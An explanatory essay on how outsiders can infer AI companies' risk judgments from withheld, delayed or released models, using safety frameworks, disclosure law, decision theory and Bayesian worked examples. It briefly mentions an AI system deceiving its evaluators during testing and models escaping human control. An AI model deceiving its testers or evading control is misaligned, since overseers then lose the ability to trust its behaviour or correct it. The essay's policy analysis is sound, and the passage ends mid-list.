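# Reading risk judgments from what AI companies choose not to deploy

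## What AI companies hold back and why outsiders try to interpret it

Two AI companies may both build a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording, but only one sells it. Journalists, regulators, researchers and customers often treat such a difference as a clue to what each company believes about the danger. They infer that the seller thinks the tool is safe enough and that the other company has worries it has not published. Sometimes they are right, but the second company may have other reasons not to sell. Its tool may sound bad, its lawyers may expect lawsuits, or it may earn most of its money from banks that would rather not buy from a company that makes voice-copying tools.

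Outsiders try to interpret what AI companies hold back because they have little other information. Once a product is on sale, users report problems, researchers and competitors analyze it, and the press covers it. A system that stays inside the company produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

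An outside reader is anyone who tries to work out what a company believes without access to its records. A journalist may want to report that a company fears its own model. A regulator must choose which products to examine first, and may grow suspicious of a firm that sells what its rivals will not. Researchers use withheld models as hints about how far the technology has come. A customer about to buy a voice tool wants to know whether a company that chose not to release one saw a problem the seller missed.

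### The forms of holding back

Deployment means making an AI model or feature available to the public, to chosen customers or to the company's own staff. Some official definitions are narrower. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most heavily trained AI models, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or testing. Under that definition, a company could truthfully say it has not deployed a model that its whole staff uses every day.

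Withholding means not offering the public something the company has built or could build. The table uses the voice tool to illustrate eight forms of withholding, and a ninth case that can look like withholding to a would-be customer.

| What happens | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The company never builds it | Engineers know how to copy voices, but managers never assign anyone to the job | Nothing |
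| The company builds it and keeps quiet | A working version runs on an internal server | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| The company announces it but withholds it | The company publishes sample recordings and keeps the tool | The samples and the stated reason |
| The company restricts it to approved users | Only film studios that pass a check can use it | The conditions of entry |
| The company releases it with an ability blocked | Anyone can generate speech, but only in stock voices | The block itself, which anyone can test |
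| The company delays it | The launch moves from March to September | The missed date, if the company had named one |
| The company withdraws it | The tool disappears two months after launch | Whatever went wrong in between, if it became public |
| The company withholds it in some countries | Americans can buy it and Europeans cannot | A pattern to compare with each country's laws |
| A government bars it | A regulator orders the company to stop offering it | The order and its legal grounds |

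Cases in the first two rows leave almost no trace, so the examples outsiders collect over-represent those companies chose to talk about. The best-known examples come from the third row. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but neither company offered the full model to the public at the time.

Restricted access includes both limiting a model to approved users and blocking some of its abilities, and a company can do both with a single model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for classifier guards, which are filters that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons, and for exemptions that let trusted users past them. A vetted laboratory can therefore use more of an ability that is blocked for ordinary customers.

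A government ban differs from the other cases because the company did not choose it. The ban is evidence of what officials believe, or of what a statute requires them to do. If the company was already selling the product, it presumably considered the risk acceptable. A company that pulls out of a country before any order arrives has made a choice, but quite possibly because of fines. People disagree about how much power governments should have over releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two company proposals from 2026. Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the US government could block or reverse a deployment that fails, while under OpenAI's plan the evaluator could not block a deployment.

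### Models that only the company uses

A company may use a model internally without making it available to the public. Kwon and Casper distinguish this internal use from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only for the company that made it. It often runs with fewer safeguards than a commercial product. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let a model read private code or launch training runs. They accept this partly because they know who the users are and can supervise employees more easily than anonymous customers.

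*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A refusal to sell a model is thus mainly a judgment about giving access to people outside the company, and need not mean that the company thinks the model is too dangerous to run. Heavy internal use is even some evidence that the company doesn't expect the model to escape its control, since a company that did would have reason to keep the model off its own servers.

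Internal use also doesn't show why the company kept the model back. Kwon and Casper observe that companies have strong incentives to reserve their most capable systems for work that is too risky, or too strategically important, to expose to outsiders. A firm might keep an AI research assistant to itself because criminals could misuse it or because rivals would buy it and catch up, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

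### What a private risk assessment contains

An outside reader is trying to infer how likely and how severe the people who decide on release believe the harm would be, whether or not they publish that assessment.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A decision to withhold does not show which of the two drove it. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance that swindlers will use its voice tool to steal $1 million within a year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that its new general-purpose model will contribute to a $1 billion disaster. The expected losses are:

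- voice tool: 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $300,000
- new model: 0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000

The company might still sell the voice tool and hold back the model, because it could compensate the fraud victims but not repair the disaster. An outsider who concludes that the company thinks a disaster more likely than not has overestimated its probability by a factor of at least 5,000.

Companies can also be cautious because they don't know whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices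 develop biological weapons. In such cases, a company's caution may reflect uncertainty more than a private judgment that the model is dangerous.

A company's liability exposure is what it could lose through lawsuits, fines or bans, and it can be low for a product that does great harm to other people or high for one that does little. A voice tool that helps thieves rob pensioners costs the company money only if someone traces the fraud back to it. A tool that imitates famous singers might do the public little injury and still bring ruinous lawsuits. Outside readers usually want to know what the company believes about harm to other people.

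"The company believes" is also shorthand for the beliefs of a few people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk that already exists, including from rivals' releases.

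Employees outside these circles may see things differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Such fears matter and may reach the people in charge, but a reader cannot assume that those people share them.

### What safety frameworks and system cards disclose

Companies publish some of their reasoning in safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the rules are conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add specified security measures, limits on use and monitoring.

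Companies respond differently when they rate a model as high-risk. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta commits to not releasing a model in its "High" risk tier and to stopping development of one in its "Critical" tier. Microsoft commits to further review and mitigation for models in its own High and Critical tiers. Two companies could therefore agree that a model is high-risk, but one would withhold it while the other worked on protections that might allow its release.

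Companies also change their frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to meet some of the industry-wide recommendations anyway, but does not commit to following them if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. A release under this policy therefore does not prove that the company considers the model safe.

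A system card is a report a company publishes on a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies also call these reports model cards, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the contents overlap in practice. A typical card gives pre-release test results, basic facts about training and the model's known limitations. California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million deploys a new model covered by the law, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so these disclosures deserve more trust than ordinary marketing.

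The duty to publish begins when a model is deployed to third parties, so a model withheld for internal use needs no public report. Large developers must instead send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed. It may redact details to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety.

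Even a full card leaves out much of what an outside reader wants. Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much danger a given company tolerates. The people responsible may also be hard to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its release rules because the company did not say who makes the decisions or fully explain their basis. SB 53 does not list commercial motives or legal advice among the items developers must report.

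The largest omission is in the kinds of harm that frameworks cover. They concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act beyond human control, and Bengio and colleagues point out that they give less emphasis to harms such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. A company that declines to sell a voice-cloning tool or a face-recognition feature will often have published no threshold for it and no card describing its tests. Outsiders then have to reason only from the fact that one company sells the product and another does not.

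## How to reason from a withheld product to a belief about risk

Anyone who concludes that a company fears voice cloning because it doesn't sell a tool that its rival sells is relying on four premises:

1. The company could release such a tool.
2. It would gain by releasing one.
3. It has formed a view of the risk.
4. That view decided the matter.

If any of these is false, the missing product doesn't show that the company is worried about the tool or that it thinks the tool is safe. Outsiders then have to rely on whatever other evidence they have.

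### How each premise can fail

A company with a capability gap cannot build, finish or afford to run the product, so it has no release decision to make. From outside, it looks the same as a company that has a finished tool on an internal server.

A company may gain more by keeping a model internal than by releasing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what AI companies would do with models capable of carrying out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Some thought a company could use the model to speed up its own research. One mentioned that selling access helps rivals copy a model through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs. A company with these motives would withhold even a model it considered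 harmless. The researchers also saw pressures to release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about new abilities.

The company may never have formed a view of the risk an outsider cares about. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and had them rank the risks of their products. They ranked risks close to the product, such as erratic behavior that would drive users away, above broader ones. Nine of the 35 ranked risks partly by what clients worried about or what the business needed at the time. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". If that developer's company held its agent back, an outsider would learn nothing about how the company rates that risk.

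A company's belief about risk can also be wrong. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the accuracy of decision-makers' beliefs about a system depends on how hard they looked for evidence, how good their tools were and whether the system deceived them during testing. An outsider who correctly infers what a company believes may still know little about how dangerous the product is.

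Finally, a company can be worried about a product's risks but withhold it for some other reason, such as fear of lawsuits or a wish to protect an existing business. The useful test is whether the company would have released the product if it had thought it safe. If its lawyers would have blocked the release anyway, an outsider can't tell from the decision whether the company was worried.

### Revealed preference and its limits

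Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from their purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a method, later called revealed preference, in which an observer records what one person buys at various prices and incomes. A shopper who could have afforded tea but took coffee has shown a preference for coffee. With enough purchases and a few basic assumptions, the observer can narrow down what the shopper would buy at other prices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls the idea "beautifully simple" but more of a thought experiment than a practical proposal, because researchers rarely see one person choose under so many conditions. The same limit applies to someone watching an AI company, who usually sees a single decision.

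The shopper also knows what coffee tastes like, whereas a company deciding on a release doesn't know whether harm will follow. Its choice therefore depends both on how likely it thinks harm is and on what it has at stake. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how choices between bets can reveal such beliefs. Someone who would rather stake $100 on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely. If the person's choices are consistent enough, an observer can derive a probability for every event, but only by assuming that money is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs.

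*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes a case where that assumption fails. A political expert believes a candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would not care about any money she won. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who reads her bets as forecasts will conclude that she expects him to lose. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a payoff depends on which state of the world comes about.

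*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a numerical example of the problem. A man is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife can pay $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If she buys it, she ends up $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means she sees a 10% chance that he will stay paralyzed. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference means she sees a 25% chance that he will stay paralyzed.

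More observations of the same kind would not help, because even a complete record of everything the wife would choose fits many different beliefs. In the standard theory, each possible outcome counts in a decision by its probability multiplied by its value to the person, so doubling the probability and halving the value changes nothing. Tsakas shows that an observer can substitute any other set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, and rescale the values so that every choice comes out the same. Savage admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious".

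It can mislead researchers in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers a selfish proposer with $100 who thinks the chance of acceptance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $50. Offering $40 would give the proposer a two-thirds chance of keeping $60, or $40 on average. Offering $50 guarantees the proposer $50, so the selfish proposer also splits the money evenly. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of motives with three sets of expectations, and four of the six offer half.

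Researchers have proposed several remedies, all of which need something beyond ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds information about what the person would prefer if the probabilities were different. Tsakas suggests bets on a side question in which the person has no stake once the main outcome is settled. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. AI companies seldom publish a probability of harm for a particular product, and nobody can make them place bets. But an outsider can often roughly estimate what a company stands to gain and lose, then ask which beliefs would fit its decision.

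### A rule for release decisions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides a decision to deploy an AI system into what the decision-makers believe about its danger and which costs and benefits they count. A simple rule combines the two. A company releases a product if:

B − C > p(L + wE)

The letters stand for:

- B: what the company gains from the release
- C: what it costs to serve the users
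- p: how likely the company thinks it is that the release will cause harm
- L: what the company itself would lose if the harm happened
- E: the harm to other people
- w: the weight the company gives to that harm, from 0 if it ignores it to 1 if it counts a dollar of other people's losses like a dollar of its own

Dividing both sides by L + wE gives the release threshold, the probability of harm above which the company would not release:

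threshold = (B − C) / (L + wE)

Suppose two companies have each built a voice-cloning tool. If it causes serious harm, each would lose $100 million and other people would lose $600 million. Both companies give other people's losses half weight, so L + wE is 100 + 0.5 × 600, or $400 million. Serving users would cost each of them $2 million. The small company expects to gain $10 million from the release, and the large one, which has more customers to sell to, expects $50 million. Their thresholds are:

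- small company: (10 − 2) / 400 = 2%
- large company: (50 − 2) / 400 = 12%

If a small company and a large company both put the probability of harm at 5%, each faces an expected loss of $20 million. That is more than the small company's net gain of $8 million but less than the large company's $48 million, so only the large company releases. An outsider who concludes that the small company sees more danger is wrong, because both companies estimate the same probability of harm and the same expected loss.

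The outsider can even rank the companies' risk estimates backwards. The table also includes a case in which the large company thinks harm is more than three times as likely as the small one does.

| Company | Net gain | Threshold | Probability it assigns to harm | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $8 million | 2% | 5% | $20 million | Withholds |
| Large | $48 million | 12% | 5% | $20 million | Releases |
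| Small | $8 million | 2% | 3% | $12 million | Withholds |
| Large | $48 million | 12% | 10% | $40 million | Releases |

The threshold depends on the weight w as well as the gain. If the large company ignored harm to others, its threshold would be 48 / 100, or 48%. If it counted that harm in full, the threshold would be 48 / 700, or about 7%. A company that put the probability of harm at 10% in both cases would release the product in the first and withhold it in the second.

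An outsider can still infer a bound on a company's risk estimate from its decision. Withholding implies that the small company puts the probability of harm above 2%, which is a weak bound, and that the large company puts it above 12%. An outsider therefore learns more from restraint when the company had a lot to gain from deploying.

In practice, an outsider has to guess at the stakes. If they know only that the net gain is between $30 million and $60 million and that L + wE is between $200 million and $800 million, the threshold could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. A decision to withhold then shows only that the company's probability is above about 4%. Companies don't make this easier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

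The rule oversimplifies by treating the company as one person and the harm as having one size. It also assumes the company can only release or withhold the product, when it can often make the product safer first. Suppose the small company, which puts the probability of harm at 5%, can buy a filter for $3 million that cuts it to 1%. Its net gain falls to $5 million, but its expected loss falls to $4 million, so it releases the product. An outsider who sees only a late launch can't tell whether the company spent the time on a filter like this or on fixing bugs.

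Some companies also promise not to weigh gains against risks in this way. Meta, for instance, has committed not to release models in its "High" risk tier, with no exception for very profitable ones. And rivals' releases can change both what a company gains from its own release and how much harm that release adds.

### Updating on a withheld product

An outsider rarely knows enough to calculate a threshold, but can still ask how often companies that are worried withhold products, and how often companies that are not worried do so too. Imagine 300 companies in a position to offer some product. All the figures that follow are invented:

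- 30% of the companies judge the risk to be high.
- One in three cannot build the product, whatever they think of the risk.
- Of those that can build it, 80% withhold it if they judge the risk high and 10% withhold it if they do not.

| | Judge the risk high | Do not judge it high |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 90 | 210 |
| Cannot build the product | 30 | 70 |
| Can build it and withhold it | 48 | 14 |
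| Can build it and release it | 12 | 126 |

An outsider who knows only that a company doesn't sell such a product has to count all the companies in the second and third rows. Of these, 78 judge the risk high and 84 don't, so the chance that this company judges it high is 78 out of 162, or about 48%. The chance was 30% before the outsider knew the product was missing, so its absence is evidence that the company judges the risk high, but the odds are still only about even.

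Suppose the outsider then learns that the product was ready to launch. This rules out the 100 companies that couldn't build it. Of the remaining 62, 48 judge the risk high, or about 77%. Learning that the product was ready changes the outsider's estimate more than learning that it was withheld.

The same calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A company with a finished product is eight times as likely to withhold it if it is worried than if it is not (80% against 10%). The odds that a company is worried start at 3 to 7, and multiplying by eight gives 24 to 7, or a probability of 77%. When the outsider doesn't know whether the company can build the product, the ratio is only about 2.2, because 87% of worried companies and 40% of the others have nothing on sale.

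The estimate is sensitive to the other two inputs. If only 10% of companies judged the risk high to begin with, withholding a finished product would raise the figure to 47% instead of 77%. The share of unworried companies that withhold anyway, assumed to be 10%, matters just as much because it covers every other reason for withholding, such as legal caution or a product that doesn't fit the brand. If those reasons led 40% of unworried companies to withhold, the ratio would fall from eight to two and the estimate from 77% to 46%. An outsider who hasn't looked into a company's legal position or existing business doesn't know which of these figures to use.

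### Do companies that warn and keep releasing believe their warnings?

Many people reason in the opposite direction, concluding that since the largest AI companies keep releasing models, they can't believe their own warnings about the danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* set out the case in June 2026. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown and OpenAI had proposed an international body with the power to slow development. In the same period, Anthropic released its most capable public model yet, and both companies filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. The article allowed that they might sincerely want rules that would bind everyone. But it pointed out that a company gives up nothing by publishing warnings, and that share sales and new models are the real commitments.

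In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

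How much a release counts against a company's warnings depends on how likely a sincere company would be to release. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company means its warnings, and that an insincere company would always release. If a sincere company would release only 20% of the time, a release lowers that 50% to about 17%. If a sincere company would release 90% of the time, a release lowers it only to about 47%.

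Under the release rule, a sincere company might well release most of the time. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are about AI as a whole over many years, whereas p is the chance that one particular release causes harm. Hubinger's fear is about superintelligence, and a person can share it while considering this year's model fairly safe. *Making Sense of the Death Race* attributes a bleaker view to some engineers, who think AI will probably kill everyone but that their own actions barely change the odds, so they may as well take the salary. If a company believes disaster is 25% likely when it releases and 24.9% likely when it doesn't, p is 0.1%.

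A company that wants everyone to slow down may also lose badly by slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives reasons to build AI other than profit. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and argues that not building it could leave the technology to authoritarian governments. For anyone who believes this, B is much larger than the company's revenue.

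Amodei also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the risk depends heavily on how developers build and safeguard their systems and so is not a fixed number. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On this view, a company can warn that careless development would be catastrophic and still release its own models because it thinks it has been careful.

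An insincere company could offer the same explanations. The explanations weaken the argument that continued releases prove bad faith, but give an outsider no positive reason to believe the warnings.

The argument is much stronger for a specific product with little money at stake. Suppose the small company announces a 10% chance that its voice tool will cause $600 million of harm to other people, and then releases it for a net gain of $8 million. For the rule to hold, L + wE must be below $80 million. If the company itself would lose $50 million, then wE is below $30 million and w is below 5%. So either the company doesn't believe its own figure or it values a dollar of other people's losses at less than five cents.

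Many critics are mainly complaining about that second possibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but writes that "it clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This accusation is about w and B, and it would stand even if Amodei fully believed his warnings. Extreme dangers make w especially important because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Beyond a certain point, a larger disaster doesn't increase L, and only concern for other people can restrain the company.

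Evidence other than releases is a better test of whether the warnings are sincere, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects several kinds. In 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity, which is hard to explain as marketing for a company that did not yet exist. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, so it is less surprising that company leaders would think so too. Alexander also lists employees who quit over safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI at the risk of losing $2 million in shares. Their resignations are good evidence of their own concern, but weaker evidence of what the remaining executives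 believe.

But the companies have something to gain from sounding worried. Experts and former officials quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies wanted public favor and a chance to help write their own rules. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* points out that the executives' motives don't affect how dangerous the technology is.

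A company gives up little by issuing warnings, so an outsider would like to see restraint that requires a sacrifice. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Yet the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much, and a company that wasn't worried about risk could also announce a delay that did it no harm.

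But the relevant evidence of Anthropic's beliefs is the loss it expected when it made the decision, and the company could not have been sure how the market would react. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, which slows the next model regardless of the share price. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds a more mixed record, in which Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

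## When one company's release changes another's decision

Suppose five companies sell a voice-copying tool and two others have built one but not released it. Some of the five may have released their tools only because a rival already had, and one of the two holdouts may be following the other. An outsider who counts these as seven separate opinions could wrongly conclude that most of the industry thinks such tools are safe enough.

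Competition also affects when companies release. Anthropic was considering releasing a new model in September 2026 to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra, soon after Anthropic's chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other that month. Two separate risk assessments finishing on the same day would be an unlikely explanation for that timing.

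### Releasing because a rival already has

The small company from the earlier example withholds its voice tool because of a 5% chance of harm that would cost the company $100 million and other people $600 million, which it counts at half weight.

Then a rival launches a similar tool. The small company still sees a 5% chance that swindlers will use its own tool to do this much harm. But it now thinks that nine times out of ten they would otherwise have done the same harm with the rival's, so the chance that its release adds to other people's losses is only 0.5%. Its own expected loss stays the same, because victims can still sue the company whose tool the swindlers used:

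- before the rival's launch: 5% × $100 million + 5% × 0.5 × $600 million = $20 million
- after the rival's launch: 5% × $100 million + 0.5% × 0.5 × $600 million = $6.5 million

The expected loss is now below the company's net gain of $8 million, so it releases the tool. Its estimate of the absolute danger is still 5%, well above its original release threshold of 2%, and only the marginal risk has changed. An outsider who sees the release might wrongly conclude that the company has stopped worrying.

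A company can't count on courts to accept the argument that a harm would have happened anyway because of its rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it to match a rival may be in a worse position, because it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

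### What the safety frameworks allow

Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compare their own models with competitors'. The table is current to that date, and Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

| Company | How rivals' models enter the decision | Conditions |
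|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with high or critical capability without comparable ones | It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
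| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None specific to this case |
| Meta | A model meets the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model | None specific to this case |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download | None specific to this case |
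| Amazon | It looks for help beyond what public research and existing tools provide, which might include other models | None specific to this case |

These clauses differ in how much an outsider can see. OpenAI has promised to say so if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can take rivals' models into account earlier, when they decide how dangerous their own model is. The same model could get a lower risk rating in June than in January because competitors released something similar in between, and an outsider might see only the lower rating.

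Williams and colleagues accept that the basic idea is reasonable, since a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But they object that a company can rarely know whether attackers can. It would have to establish how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk unchanged. Companies have trouble answering the first two questions even about their own models. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

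Whether a release adds to total risk when a rival already offers a similar model depends on the type of harm. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using the two together. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, are likely to increase with the number of people exposed, whatever rivals do. If one poorly controlled model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that probability.

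Even companies that made these comparisons perfectly could together lower safety standards. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One careless company could suddenly lead all the others to drop their safeguards, or standards could slip gradually as each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total. If ten releases in a row each raised total risk by 5%, the total would be 63% higher, though every company could truthfully say it had added little.

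### How Anthropic changed its policy on pausing

In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the commitment to pause, which many people took to be binding, already depended on what rivals did.

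Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment and changed the default level of safeguards, as GovAI explains. Anthropic previously planned for strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. It now starts from a lower level and commits to the stronger safeguards only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had in place.

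The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

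"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Neither commitment covers the case the company says it fears, in which some competitors are close behind and careless. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

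The change means outsiders can infer even less from a release about how Anthropic judges risk. Under the old policy, a release suggested that Anthropic thought its safeguards kept risk acceptable, unless it had used the competitor clause. That inference was already weak because, as GovAI notes, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, a release no longer suggests that Anthropic thinks its safeguards keep risk acceptable. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its published Risk Report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision, so outsiders can look there to see whether a rival's release mattered.

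GovAI thinks the new arrangement is more honest than a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. The drawback is the loss of a clear signal. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to stop. A report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and still defends deployment will not get the same reaction.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is better evidence of concern than a delay triggered by a rival's conduct would be, since the stated reason is about Anthropic's own safeguards. But Johnson also reports that Amodei meant the pause to nudge other companies toward a larger halt, which gave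 Anthropic a reason to hold back beyond the danger of the models themselves.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

A company might also release a dangerous model because it thinks withholding would achieve little. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out a mathematical model of when this is true. A laboratory has already built an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense, and can choose among four policies:

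- keep it under controlled access
- give it to selected defenders first and let everyone download it later
- let everyone download it now, with safeguards that skilled users can remove
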